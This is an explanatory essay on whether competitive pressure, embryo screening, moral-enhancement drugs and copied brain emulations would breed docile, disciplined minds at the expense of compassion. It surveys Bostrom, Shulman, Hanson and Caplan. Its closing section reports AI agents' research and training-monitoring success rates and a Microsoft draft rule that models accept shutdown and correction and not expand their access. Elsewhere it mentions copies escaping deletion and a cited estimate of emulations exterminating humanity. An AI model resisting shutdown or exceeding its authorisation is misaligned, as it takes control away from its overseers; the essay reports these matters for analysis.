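NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes three American companies that screen embryos. Orchid estimates only the risk of disease. Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, while Nucleus adds eye and hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Screening costs up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. By May 2026 the companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents. In December CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reported that Nucleus was screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicting traits.

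The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use this kind of screening. A week before Nucleus launched its new score, an advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately pick out the smartest embryo. Nucleus planned to appeal, according to Freedom Bunker.

The customers NPR interviewed mostly wanted to avoid disease. A tax accountant with type 1 diabetes hoped to spare his child the same illness. Another man worried mainly about Alzheimer's, but he and his wife also wanted the smartest children they could have.

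When asked about character, parents don't seem to want Harari's disciplined people. *Mothers want extraversion over conscientiousness or intelligence for their children*, a 2017 study by Latham and von Stumm, surveyed 142 mothers in Britain with babies under a year old. For each of the Big Five traits, the mothers chose which of its six narrower parts they most wanted for their child. They then ranked these five choices together with intelligence.

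| Quality | Mothers who ranked it first | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen part of extraversion | 51% | 1.98 |
| Chosen part of agreeableness | 20% | 2.81 |
| Chosen part of openness | 10% | 3.48 |
| Intelligence | 10% | 3.57 |
| Chosen part of conscientiousness | 9% | 3.51 |
| Chosen part of neuroticism | 0% | 5.67 |

Of the traits within extraversion, most mothers chose cheerfulness or friendliness. Of those within conscientiousness, just over half chose striving for achievement, which is very different from obedience. The method probably favoured extraversion, because it is easy to want "cheerfulness" for a baby, while intelligence had no similarly appealing component. The sample was also small and included no fathers, and 122 of the mothers had degrees. Latham and von Stumm suggest that mothers may value intelligence more once their children start school.

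Parents may also choose differently when a company offers them a specific benefit. In a survey published in *Science* in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that embryo screening was free and safe and would raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 university from 3% to 5%. About 38% said they would probably use it.

A mother who most wants a friendly child can therefore receive a report that ranks her embryos by intelligence but not by friendliness. If she has no other reason to prefer one embryo, she may well choose the one with the highest score. Like an employer who can count visits but can't measure comfort, she may act on a trait she cares less about because it is the one with a number.

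### Whether scattered choices protect variety

Parents who choose independently are likely to preserve more variety than a ministry that chooses for everyone, but only if their reasons differ. One couple may pick the embryo with the lowest risk of heart disease, another may pick the one predicted to grow tallest, and a third may decline genetic testing.

Parents' choices can change the makeup of a population even when no government directs them. In South Korea, couples who wanted a son used ultrasound scans and abortion to avoid having daughters, and by 1990 about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls. Sons carried on the family line and were expected to support their parents in old age, so many couples made the same choice for the same reasons. As those expectations weakened, the ratio fell, and it was back to normal by the 2010s.

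Schools and employers could give parents a shared reason to choose intelligence. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, who imagined offering parents a child with three times the usual chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that such companies press parents to help their children compete from the start of life. Meyer and colleagues found that people were more willing to use screening when they imagined that most others used it.

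Employers and governments could also influence parents through what they pay for. Large American employers already pay for some workers' IVF, and a few could add embryo scores. A government that funds fertility treatment could cover screening for disease but not for height, or could offer a free score for intelligence. Parents could still refuse, as they could in Singapore. Such a subsidy would probably cause less anger than Lee's scheme did, because it would not visibly move other people's children down a queue.

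For now, steering parents' choice of embryos could have only a limited effect. About one American birth in 40 follows IVF. If all those parents chose the most intelligent of five embryos, and the companies' figures are right, the average IQ of that year's babies would rise by about 0.13 points. If every couple did the same, the average would rise by about 5 points. The babies' IQs would still vary almost as much, with the standard deviation falling from 15 to about 14.6, because most of the differences between people have causes that the genetic score doesn't capture. The babies would probably be no less kind, since the known genetic correlations give little sign that raising intelligence lowers compassion. Selection over many generations, or technology that produced hundreds of embryos from lab-grown eggs, could have a larger effect.

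### Buchanan: productivity and shared gains

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan expects governments to take a strong interest in enhancement, and he is fairly optimistic about it. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he argued that people have been enhancing themselves for thousands of years through farming, writing, schools and science. Governments promoted literacy and vaccination partly because educated and healthy people produce more, and he thought they would promote biomedical enhancements for the same reason.

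Buchanan mainly argues that many such gains would spread to people who were not enhanced. A drug that improved memory might help a chemist discover a medicine that everyone could use. Some abilities, such as reading, also become more valuable as more people have them, because a letter is useless if the recipient can't read it. A government that wants a productive country therefore has a reason to make enhancement cheap and widely available instead of leaving it to the rich.

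Iodised salt is a better test of this than East German sport. Lack of iodine in the womb damages a child's brain. American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924, with the encouragement of public health officials. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) used the test scores of American recruits in the Second World War to estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population. This was treatment rather than enhancement, but it shows that a cheap measure can raise the intelligence of millions of people without any sign that they became cold or obedient.

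East Germany's programme could not have spread its gains in this way, because each event has only one gold medal. Singapore's scheme was supposed to serve the whole economy, but it rewarded graduates with places at good schools, which other families then could not have. Buchanan's optimism therefore depends a good deal on whether an enhancement creates something new or only gives someone an advantage over others. Extra intelligence can do both, since a clever engineer may design a safer bridge but may also take a university place that another applicant would have had.

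Buchanan also disputed the idea that the human mind is a delicately balanced whole, an idea close to Harari's fear of an "internal ecological disaster". He argued that evolution works more like a tinkerer than a master engineer, and has left people with bad backs and poor defences against many diseases. He thought that improving one part need not upset the rest. He still advised caution, such as preferring changes that are reversible and stay within the range of abilities people already have. East German doctors ignored both precautions when they gave male hormones to 14-year-old girls.

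Buchanan's argument is weaker on which abilities a government would promote. He meant productivity broadly, as the power to create whatever people value, and compassion could count towards that. A finance ministry is likely to use a narrower measure. If a woman cuts her working hours to care for her dying father, national income falls, however much good she does. A government guided by such figures could share enhancement widely and fairly and still neglect the traits Harari is worried about.

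### Persson and Savulescu: enhancing moral traits

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar worry. In a 2008 article and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argued that making people cleverer without making them more moral is dangerous, because it is usually much easier to do great harm than great good. One person can kill a hundred people in a few minutes, but very few people ever have the chance to save a hundred. As knowledge spreads, more people will be able to build weapons that kill millions, and one person who wants to kill that many would be enough to do it.

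Like the British and German defence planners, Persson and Savulescu thought that people's evolved concern for their kin and the near future is too narrow for modern problems. People respond more strongly to one injured child in front of them than to a million people whom climate change may harm in 50 years. Persson and Savulescu concluded that scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside moral education. In the 2008 article, they wrote that if such treatments proved safe, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory, because those who need them most are the least likely to volunteer.

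The philosopher John Harris replied in 2011 that such treatments could take away the freedom to do wrong, and that virtue is worth little without it. He preferred to improve people's reasoning. Persson and Savulescu answered that someone who has become more sympathetic is no less free than someone who was born that way. A naturally kind woman who would never hit a child is still free. Their answer is more convincing for a drug that an adult chooses to take than for one that a government adds to the water supply.

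The drugs they discussed also don't simply make people more moral. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, seemed to make people more trusting in some early experiments, but later attempts to repeat these results often failed. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2010) found that it made men more generous towards their own group but not towards outsiders. An army might want such a drug, since it already values loyalty among comrades more than sympathy for strangers. According to Franke and Berendonk, East German sports doctors also had oxytocin on their list of doping substances.

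Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, a common antidepressant. The volunteers became less willing to harm one person to save several others in imagined dilemmas, and less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. One observer could call their response to unfair offers greater compassion, because rejecting an offer leaves the other player with nothing, while another could say that the drug made people put up with injustice. An employer who paid badly would have a reason to prefer the first description.

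Somebody would have to choose between such descriptions before giving the drug to millions of people. Persson and Savulescu hoped to avoid much of the disagreement over that choice by concentrating on altruism and justice, which nearly every moral tradition values. But people who endorse both words still disagree about whether a soldier should refuse an order, or how much a rich country owes to a poor one. Persson and Savulescu also acknowledged that the people in charge of moral enhancement would not have been through it, and would have the same narrow sympathies as everybody else.

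Letting a government decide which traits to favour would be particularly risky. East Germany already had an official ideal of character, the "socialist personality", and Spitzer and Bley describe how it presented its athletes as models of that ideal. If its doctors had found a drug for altruism, the party would probably have defined altruism as devotion to the state. Leaving the decision to parents would avoid a single official definition, and in the British survey one mother in five ranked a part of agreeableness first. But parents who wanted a more compassionate child would need a reliable score for compassion, which no company has.

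## Competition and the case of copied minds

Kind parents, angry voters and stubborn employees can protect sensitivity only as long as they can bear the disadvantages. A country that bans a drug that suppresses guilt may win fewer battles, and an agency that lets its nurses sit with lonely patients may have to charge more than its rivals. If competitors without these protections always overtake those with them, the protections will disappear whatever people want. That would support the last premise of Harari's argument, that nothing offsets the pressure.

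### Bostrom's world without fun

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) argued against the belief that evolution, including the evolution of technology and organisations, will keep producing things that people value. He thought nobody had good grounds to be confident of either a good outcome or a disaster.

Bostrom's examples of what people value include humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting. People enjoy these for their own sake, but the taste for them evolved because it once helped their ancestors survive and have children. He suggested that in future the most successful way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", a scenario he called "All-Work-And-No-Fun". In a second scenario, minds that run on computers buy their arithmetic, their language and eventually their decisions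 from specialist programs, until nobody in a rich and clever society feels anything.

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for conscious beings that keep interests such as art, love, sport and good food for their own sake. This category only partly overlaps with sensitive people, since an agent who enjoys all of these things may still care little about strangers.

People today leave far fewer descendants than they could. Few men donate as much sperm as they could, and couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. Human reproduction is also slow. Bostrom thought both limits would disappear if people could make brain emulations, hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains that could work and be duplicated. An emulation could copy itself almost instantly, so the population might double within days. The population would soon outgrow the economy, and average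 income would fall until it barely covered the cost of staying alive. An emulation that spent an hour a day on music instead of working might then not earn enough to survive.

However, the populations that multiply fastest can still be joyful. Bostrom cites 1953 research on the Hutterites, a Christian group whose women had nine children on average. They oppose birth control and regard large families as a blessing from God. Their way of life spread quickly and was intensely religious and communal, so in their case competition favoured something close to spirituality.

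Bostrom doubts that art and humour would survive as ways to advertise a mind's abilities, as a large tail advertises a peacock's health. Copied minds would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, as lenders now read bank statements instead of judging a borrower by his suit. Some displays also use up resources without creating anything of value in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America competed by destroying their own wealth.

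### Two ways of being outcompeted

Eudaemonic agents could lose their resources to more efficient agents and die out. Or they could survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the more efficient agents would have used up resources that could have supported many more good lives.

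An example with invented figures shows how one outcome can lead to the other. Suppose two kinds of emulation sell their labour. The all-work kind works all the time and earns £100 a year. The eudaemonic kind spends a fifth of its time on music and friends and earns £80. Each emulation pays £75 a year for the computer it runs on and uses whatever is left to make copies of itself, which cost £250 each. The all-work emulations increase by 10% a year and the eudaemonic ones by 2%, so the eudaemonic share falls even though their numbers rise. But the new workers push wages down. Once wages have dropped by more than 6.25%, a eudaemonic emulation earns less than £75 and can no longer pay for its computer, while an all-work emulation still has money left over.

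Bostrom did not think that banning the more efficient agents would work. New kinds would keep appearing as minds learned and changed, and stopping this might require a completely static society. A ban would also waste the useful work such agents could do. He preferred to tax them and subsidise the eudaemonic ones. In the example, if the two kinds are equally numerous, a tax of £10 on each all-work emulation pays for a subsidy of £10 to each eudaemonic one, and both then grow at the same rate:

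| | All-work emulation | Eudaemonic emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings | £100 | £80 |
| Yearly cost of its computer | £75 | £75 |
| Growth in numbers without a tax | 10% | 2% |
| Growth in numbers with the tax and subsidy | 6% | 6% |

People who value music and friendship could instead spend their own money on them, without help from any government. Bostrom gives three reasons why that might not be enough:

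- Property rights may fail. More productive agents might become strong enough to rob the others, either by force or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. They would also be first to reach resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space.
- Values may drift. If 1% of eudaemonic agents turned into pure workers in each generation and none turned back, only about 37% would be left after 100 generations, and copied minds could get through 100 generations quickly.
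- The survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, which means that everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a million people would each give £10 to a conservation fund if the others did. Any one of them can keep her £10 and leave the fund almost unchanged, so they may all keep their money.

### Why one country could not do it alone

A country that taxed its most productive agents would weaken itself against countries that didn't. In the example, its emulations would increase by 6% a year, while those of a rival with only all-work emulations and no tax would increase by 10%. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in this way. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, so it has no outside competitors to overtake it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable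 alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or a shared moral code that people reliably enforced.

The argument also applies to ordinary economies. Suppose two powers start out equal, but one protects leisure and conscience and grows by 3% a year, while the other protects neither and grows by 4%. The slower power's share of their combined economy would fall from half to about 28% after one century and 13% after two. It might give up its protections long before then, because its leaders can foresee this decline. Unproven stories about Chinese super-soldiers could frighten American officials in the same way.

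But the slower power would also be 19 times richer after the first century than at the start. Its citizens could go on playing music and refusing bad orders, as long as the larger power left them alone. They would be outcompeted only in Bostrom's milder sense, which many of them might not mind.

Differences in growth also rarely last for a century. Japan's economy grew by about 10% a year in the 1960s but has grown by only about 1% a year since the early 1990s. Countries that fall behind can copy their rivals' inventions, and those ahead may run out of easy improvements. If the two growth rates in the example became equal after 30 years, the slower power would keep about 43% of the combined economy from then on.

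Protecting sensitivity may not slow growth at all. The economist Robin Hanson argues this in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander expected competition to lead to copied minds being drugged until they thought only about their work. Hanson answered that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that people who build good relationships at work often do better than those who only do their tasks. He thought love and sex could help form such relationships. He also pointed out that Alexander wrote long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, and would probably not get more done if a drug kept his mind on the task at hand. The trial in which stimulants made people work longer but less well on packing problems gives Hanson's argument some support.

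These arguments justify keeping sensitivity only as far as it is useful. A company that learns its staff need a ten-minute break every hour has no reason to give them a free afternoon. But real economies leave some room for more than is useful. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, and Germany has remained one of the richest countries in the world for decades.

### A singleton would also select

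Bostrom's remedy would give enormous power to one organisation, a singleton, which would have to decide what kinds of mind to favour. To tax one kind and subsidise another, its officials would have to tell them apart. If they used hours spent at concerts to measure love of music, as they might, an emulation that cared only about money would learn to go to concerts. The officials might also define good character to suit themselves. East Germany's leaders had an official ideal of character too, but an athlete could flee to the West, whereas nobody could flee from a singleton and no rival would overtake it if it chose badly.

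Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he left open whether anyone should try to create one now. He also stressed that a singleton could be a minimal structure that rarely interfered in people's lives. His definition is so broad that a lasting treaty among all the leading powers would count. This makes the claim that only a singleton could help less alarming, but it also leaves largely open how much power such an arrangement would need.

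### Copying the best worker

Armies and companies normally have to choose from the people who apply, and no two applicants are the same. Brain emulation would remove this limit. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulations, or "ems". In his scenario, engineers scan a person's brain in microscopic detail and simulate it neuron by neuron on a computer. The simulation thinks and behaves as that person would, but it can run much faster than a human brain, and its owner can copy it like any other file.

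Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, gives the example of Google filling a thousand programming vacancies by copying one very clever and hard-working person a thousand times. Wages would fall to the cost of running the copies. A hospital could give an emulated surgeon one good night's sleep and save a copy. It could run that copy until it grew tired, delete it after its last operation, and start again with the rested version, so the surgeon would never need to sleep again. Hanson expects many emulations to accept this calmly, because deletion would feel to them like forgetting a day while other copies carried on.

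Nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson assumed that emulation would arrive in perhaps a century or so, before other kinds of AI could do most human work. Recent progress in AI makes that order look unlikely. The case is still useful for testing Harari's argument because an employer who could copy minds would have almost unlimited power to select workers.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 vacancies and 10,000 applicants. If it hires the most disciplined tenth, they will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in discipline. If it can copy people, it needs only the most disciplined applicant, who will typically be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If discipline and compassion had a correlation of −0.3, the firm could expect the copies to be almost 1.2 standard deviations less compassionate than the average applicant, compared with about half a standard deviation for the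 1,000 separate hires. If the correlation were +0.2, it could expect the copies to be almost 0.8 standard deviations more compassionate than the average applicant.

However, a single person can differ greatly from such an average, and all 1,000 workers in this firm would share her character. If she were callous, no kinder colleague would be there to object. Copying might therefore do more harm by removing variety than by lowering average compassion.

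### Copies that die for the group

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour the willingness to be deleted. He called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could get more work from the same computers. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save a copy at its best moment, run it on a task that takes less than an hour, then delete it and start a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for short tasks. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, use the best pupils as the model for the next generation, and delete the rest. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape rather than be deleted.

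The group could also ensure loyalty by putting one emulation through exhaustive tests and staged temptations, then filling every post with copies of it. Experience might gradually change a copy's values, so the group would replace each one after a short time.

Some people might already be willing to live like this. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought he dies. People who think the traveller survives may be less afraid of deletion if a copy will carry on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Employers could choose such people to copy and train them to strengthen these attitudes.

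Once competition had pushed wages down to the cost of computing, even a small advantage in output would let superorganisms outbid everyone else. A country that banned them would fall behind countries that did not. Shulman, drawing on Hanson, considers economies that double every few weeks. If one power's economy doubled 12 times a year and an equal rival's grew a tenth more slowly, the rival's share of their combined economy would fall from half to about 30% in one year. Superorganisms might also be more willing to start a war. Self-concerned people would be horrified by an attack in which they won everything but lost 90% of their population, whereas a superorganism would expect to replace its losses quickly on captured computers.

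Shulman agreed with Bostrom that a singleton could restrain this competition, and he thought emulation would make one easier to build. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of loyal copies, perhaps enough to assign one to watch every resident. It could use them to protect a democratic constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Rival states could enforce treaties through joint teams of inspectors, and each state could regularly restore its inspectors to an earlier saved version so that they brought no secrets home. Shulman suggested choosing and training the earliest emulations for benevolence, since their values might shape everything that followed.

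A copy that gives its life for its group is extremely disciplined, but it may also love its fellow copies, much as soldiers love their comrades. If competition rewards care only within the group, however, Shulman's argument gives no reason to expect concern for outsiders to last.

### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain and that groups don't need many of them. Teams and firms often share values closely, but nations and species do so much less, though they would also gain from working together. Large groups have to adapt to different circumstances, and finding and correcting every difference in values would be hard. Even people who want exactly the same thing can fail to coordinate.

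He also thought that a group of short-lived copies of one mind would be bad at learning. A copy that spends years selling machinery and another that spends years repairing it will each become good at its job, but it may be impossible to merge them into one mind that knows both. If the group keeps returning to one saved version, it will have to use a worker who is fairly good at everything instead of a specialist. Evolution has already made people fairly good at loyal teamwork, so making them even more loyal might weaken another trait, such as mental agility.

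Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would bring most of the benefits Shulman described. An emulation can settle the terms before it makes a copy, while the two are still one person. The copy might start with a sum of money and accept that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Farmers have long faced a similar threat, because those who couldn't grow enough food starved.

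A woman may agree in the morning that her copy will run for only one day, but by evening the copy may want to live another day. The employer will then need guards or courts to enforce the agreement, unless it copies people who will not object. Hanson grants that competition would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but he expects this pressure to be much weaker than a superorganism would require. He and Shulman therefore disagree mainly about how much self-sacrifice competition would reward.

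### Caplan's humble workaholics

In June 2016, Hanson's friend and colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist at George Mason University, attacked the assumption in Hanson's *The Age of Em* that emulations would behave much like people today. Since employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group, Caplan asked why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, whom he described as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He also asked why owners would not threaten emulations with pain. Employers avoid hurting free workers because those workers would quit, which an owned emulation could not do.

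This prospect did not distress Caplan. He doubted that emulations would be conscious, and he thought humans would be safer if emulations were docile. But his forecast doesn't depend on either view, and a reader who thinks emulations would feel pain will find it terrible.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that workers have varied greatly in how hard they work and how much they obey, while remaining recognisably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and emulations might work that hard and still have personalities. He thought emulations were best compared with the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and nobody gets good work from those people by threatening to hurt them. Research on motivation suggested to him that threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical work.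 Employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other methods.

Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that nearly all this research concerns workers who are free to quit. When they are not, he argued, terror works even for complex tasks. His example was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists, fearing execution if they failed, quickly produced a bomb. He agreed that labour-camp prisoners usually produced little, but said the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. Past slave owners also had to offer rewards because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine slaves out of ten. The owner of a thousand copies of one mind could find out what one copy could achieve and demand the same from the rest.

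The Soviet example is weaker than Caplan suggests. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in 1949, but besides the threat of execution they had stolen American plans, generous rewards, and a strong wish to defend their country. American and British scientists had already built the first bomb without that threat, so free scientists could do this kind of work just as fast. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left their project in late 1944 when he concluded that Germany was not building a bomb, and the others finished without him the next summer. But his departure supports Caplan's point about selection, because an employer choosing a physicist to copy would have had good reason to avoid him, however able he was.

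### What slavery research can settle

Hanson asked Caplan to check random pages of *The Age of Em*. Caplan judged about 80% of the claims he examined to be wrong, but Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, counted only 63% from Caplan's own marks. Hanson calculated that this figure would fall to 31% if Caplan did not assume that emulations would be robot-like, so their dispute about docility accounted for about half of the claims marked wrong. Hanson asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who were robot-like, and Caplan referred him to economic research on slavery.

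Hanson summarised that research in *The Future of Slavery*. He described four ways in which an owner can use power over another person:

- Full control means directing nearly everything the slave does, often under threat of pain. Owners used it for rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton.
- Mixed control leaves the slave to decide many details and lets him keep some of what he earns. It was more common among domestic slaves and in complex jobs.
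- Under a debt arrangement, the worker chooses his own job and home but owes the owner a fixed sum or a share of his income.
- With a ransom, the slave or his family buys his freedom.

Hanson concluded that full control would suit few jobs in an economy of emulations, because most of the work would be complex. He found no research on whether docile slaves were more productive. He reported that personality researchers link docility with higher agreeableness and neuroticism and lower openness. If so, an employer who copied the most docile people would get workers who were rather kind and anxious but less responsive to art, which fits only part of Harari's warning.

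Hanson found that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves whose sellers guaranteed that they would not run away. This is at least indirect evidence that owners valued docility, but he gave it little weight.

The economic historian Bradley Hansen then corrected several of Hanson's claims in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016). Hanson had stated that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South, but the proportion was at least 25% in Tennessee and as high as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also put the share of slave babies with white fathers at 1–2% and called the subject overrated. Hansen replied that nobody knows the true figure, and that as many as 10% of former slaves told African-American interviewers that their father was white. He added that historians do not treat indentured servitude, in which people sold their labour for a fixed period, as equivalent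 to slavery.

Hanson had also wondered why owners did not let more slaves buy their freedom on credit, and suggested that credit markets might have failed. Hansen pointed out that Southern credit markets were well developed and helped owners to buy slaves. If so, Hanson's other explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations, becomes more important. Slavery was also much more common in the South than Hanson had stated, but these corrections don't affect his argument that slavery suits simple jobs better than complex ones.

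### Profit, output and monitoring

In July Caplan qualified his case, writing that "a large majority" of emulations, rather than all, would effectively be slaves with little personality. He argued that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Their first owners would choose which brains to copy and would have excellent information about what each copy could do. He thought that, apart from law and morality, poor information was the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves.

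A reader, Peter McCluskey, questioned the claim about information. If emulations run much faster than people and a human owner checks on them once a day, three or four years will pass for the emulations between checks. Owners would have to rely on emulated managers in the meantime, and those managers would need discretion, so full control would be harder than if the owners could always watch.

Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* identified the core issue as whether docile slavery "robustly wins productivity competitions". Later that month, Caplan (2016) distinguished output from profit, which is what owners care about. He argued that a slave can earn more for an owner than a free worker does for an employer, because a free worker can demand better pay by threatening to leave. A docile slave is more profitable still, because the owner spends nothing on frightening him. Caplan noted that owners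 used to send rebellious slaves to professional "breakers" to make them docile, and that copying a docile person would be quicker.

Caplan's older teaching notes, published by Econlib (2012), suggest a problem with applying this to emulations. According to the notes, renting a slave cost about as much as hiring a free worker. A slave was valuable because his owner kept the difference between that market wage and the cost of feeding and housing him. In Hanson's scenario, this difference almost disappears. If running an emulation costs £100 a day and competition has pushed wages down to £101, an owner who enslaves one gains £1 a day. He will lose money if guarding it costs more than that, or if resentment reduces its output by even 1%.

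Slavery would therefore be most profitable early on, while copies were scarce and wages were high. Later, legal ownership would bring little gain, but employers could still benefit from docile workers, who need no guard and don't argue about terms. The selection that Caplan predicted could therefore continue even if no emulation were enslaved.

Fear of revolt gives owners another reason to select docile minds. Caplan (2016) reported that, at a public debate that October, Hanson put the chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation at 30%. Hanson later said he had meant 30% at most. An owner who took even a much smaller risk seriously might accept somewhat lower output in return for workers who would never rebel.

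### Whether the best work needs initiative

If the most valuable work is simple and easy to check, Caplan's docile emulations will do it cheaply. But if it requires noticing problems nobody pointed out, questioning a bad plan or persuading a customer, an employer who insists on docility will lose business to one who doesn't.

Plantation records are consistent with both sides, because cotton picking is the kind of work where Hanson expects threats to succeed. Hanson's earlier post *Self-Control Is Slavery* quotes an estimate that farms using slave labour were 28% more productive than free farms in the South. Economic historians have disputed such estimates, and higher output from people who could not refuse to work is no evidence that the system was good. Skilled slaves in cities, whose work was harder to supervise, more often kept some of their earnings.

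Slave owners did not always use their power to increase output. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson described a book of advice that Southern slave owners wrote for one another. Owners made rules about when slaves could wash, whom they could talk to and which church they could attend, and often enforced these rules with beatings. Many of the rules had little to do with work, and Hanson suggested that owners were mostly displaying their dominance. If he is right, fiercer competition might reduce this kind of control, because owners who indulged in it would lose money. He acknowledged that if such control did make people more productive, competition would spread it.

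The answer probably differs between jobs, and an employer using emulation could copy a docile person to check invoices and an inventive one to design products. If Hanson is right, employers would then still want some lively and independent workers, but those workers would not necessarily be compassionate. Initiative helps a researcher find a better medicine or a better weapon. Many of the physicists who stayed on the bomb project after Rotblat left had as much initiative as he did, and an employer who wanted another bomb could have copied one of them.

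## Whether obedient machines remove the need for obedient people

Employers cannot copy a physicist, but they can already run thousands of copies of a program that does part of a physicist's work. This suggests an objection to the premise that nothing offsets the pressure on people's characters, because an organisation that can buy tireless, compliant software has little reason to breed, drug or train people to resemble it.

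### The objection in steps

The argument has four steps:

1. Organisations want discipline for the work it gets done, and have no use for it otherwise.
2. Software can do a growing share of the work that most needs discipline, such as checking, monitoring and repeating.
3. For that work, software is cheaper and quicker to obtain than altered people.
4. Organisations will therefore buy the software and leave people's characters alone.

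An example with invented costs shows when the third step holds. An insurance clerk costs £40,000 a year and checks 4,000 claims, or £10 a claim. For £2,000 a year, the insurer could raise her output by 15% with coaching and attention drugs. Or it could pay £1 a claim for an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. A clerk would then review each result in a fifth of the time she usually spends on a claim, and redo any claim the agent got wrong.

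| | Cost per claim | Clerks needed for 400,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clerks | £10.00 | 100 |
| Clerks on the programme | £9.13 | 87 |
| Agent that succeeds 23% of the time | £10.70 | 97 |
| Agent that succeeds 46% of the time | £8.40 | 74 |
| Agent that succeeds 79% of the time | £5.10 | 41 |

An insurer that used embryo selection to get better clerks would wait about 20 years for the first of them. The weakest AI agent wastes money, but the middle one is already a better option than such a programme.

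The fourth step doesn't quite follow, however. Each clerk who stays would still produce work worth £6,000 more a year on a programme that costs £2,000 per clerk. The agent reduces the number of people the insurer would want to alter, but not the gain from altering each one. The objection is stronger when altering people has a large fixed cost, such as the cost of developing a drug. The programme would save the insurer about £350,000 a year without an agent but only about £140,000 with the best one, so a fixed cost of £250,000 would exceed the saving only if the insurer had the agent.

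### What agents can do

The success rates in the table come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which measured them on AI research, not insurance. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The 79% is their success rate at monitoring training runs, which means watching a new model's training for signs of trouble. This takes the kind of sustained vigilance for which air forces gave pilots stimulants. The agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

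Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. It also reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This is a clear preference for replacing a person with a machine, although all 28 work for the company that makes the model.

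Agents can be expensive. The median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 days. People also need to check the work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If reviewing a claim took half as long as doing it, the middle agent in the example would cost £11.40 a claim, more than an ordinary clerk.

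### Writing discipline into machines

Companies now write down the discipline they want from machines. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the draft requires a model to accept interruption, correction and shutdown. The model must not set its own goals, give itself more access, or keep working after its authorisation expires. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, Microsoft expects it to fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. One planned test, described in InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), checks whether a model halts a file transfer without undoing the completed part on its own initiative.

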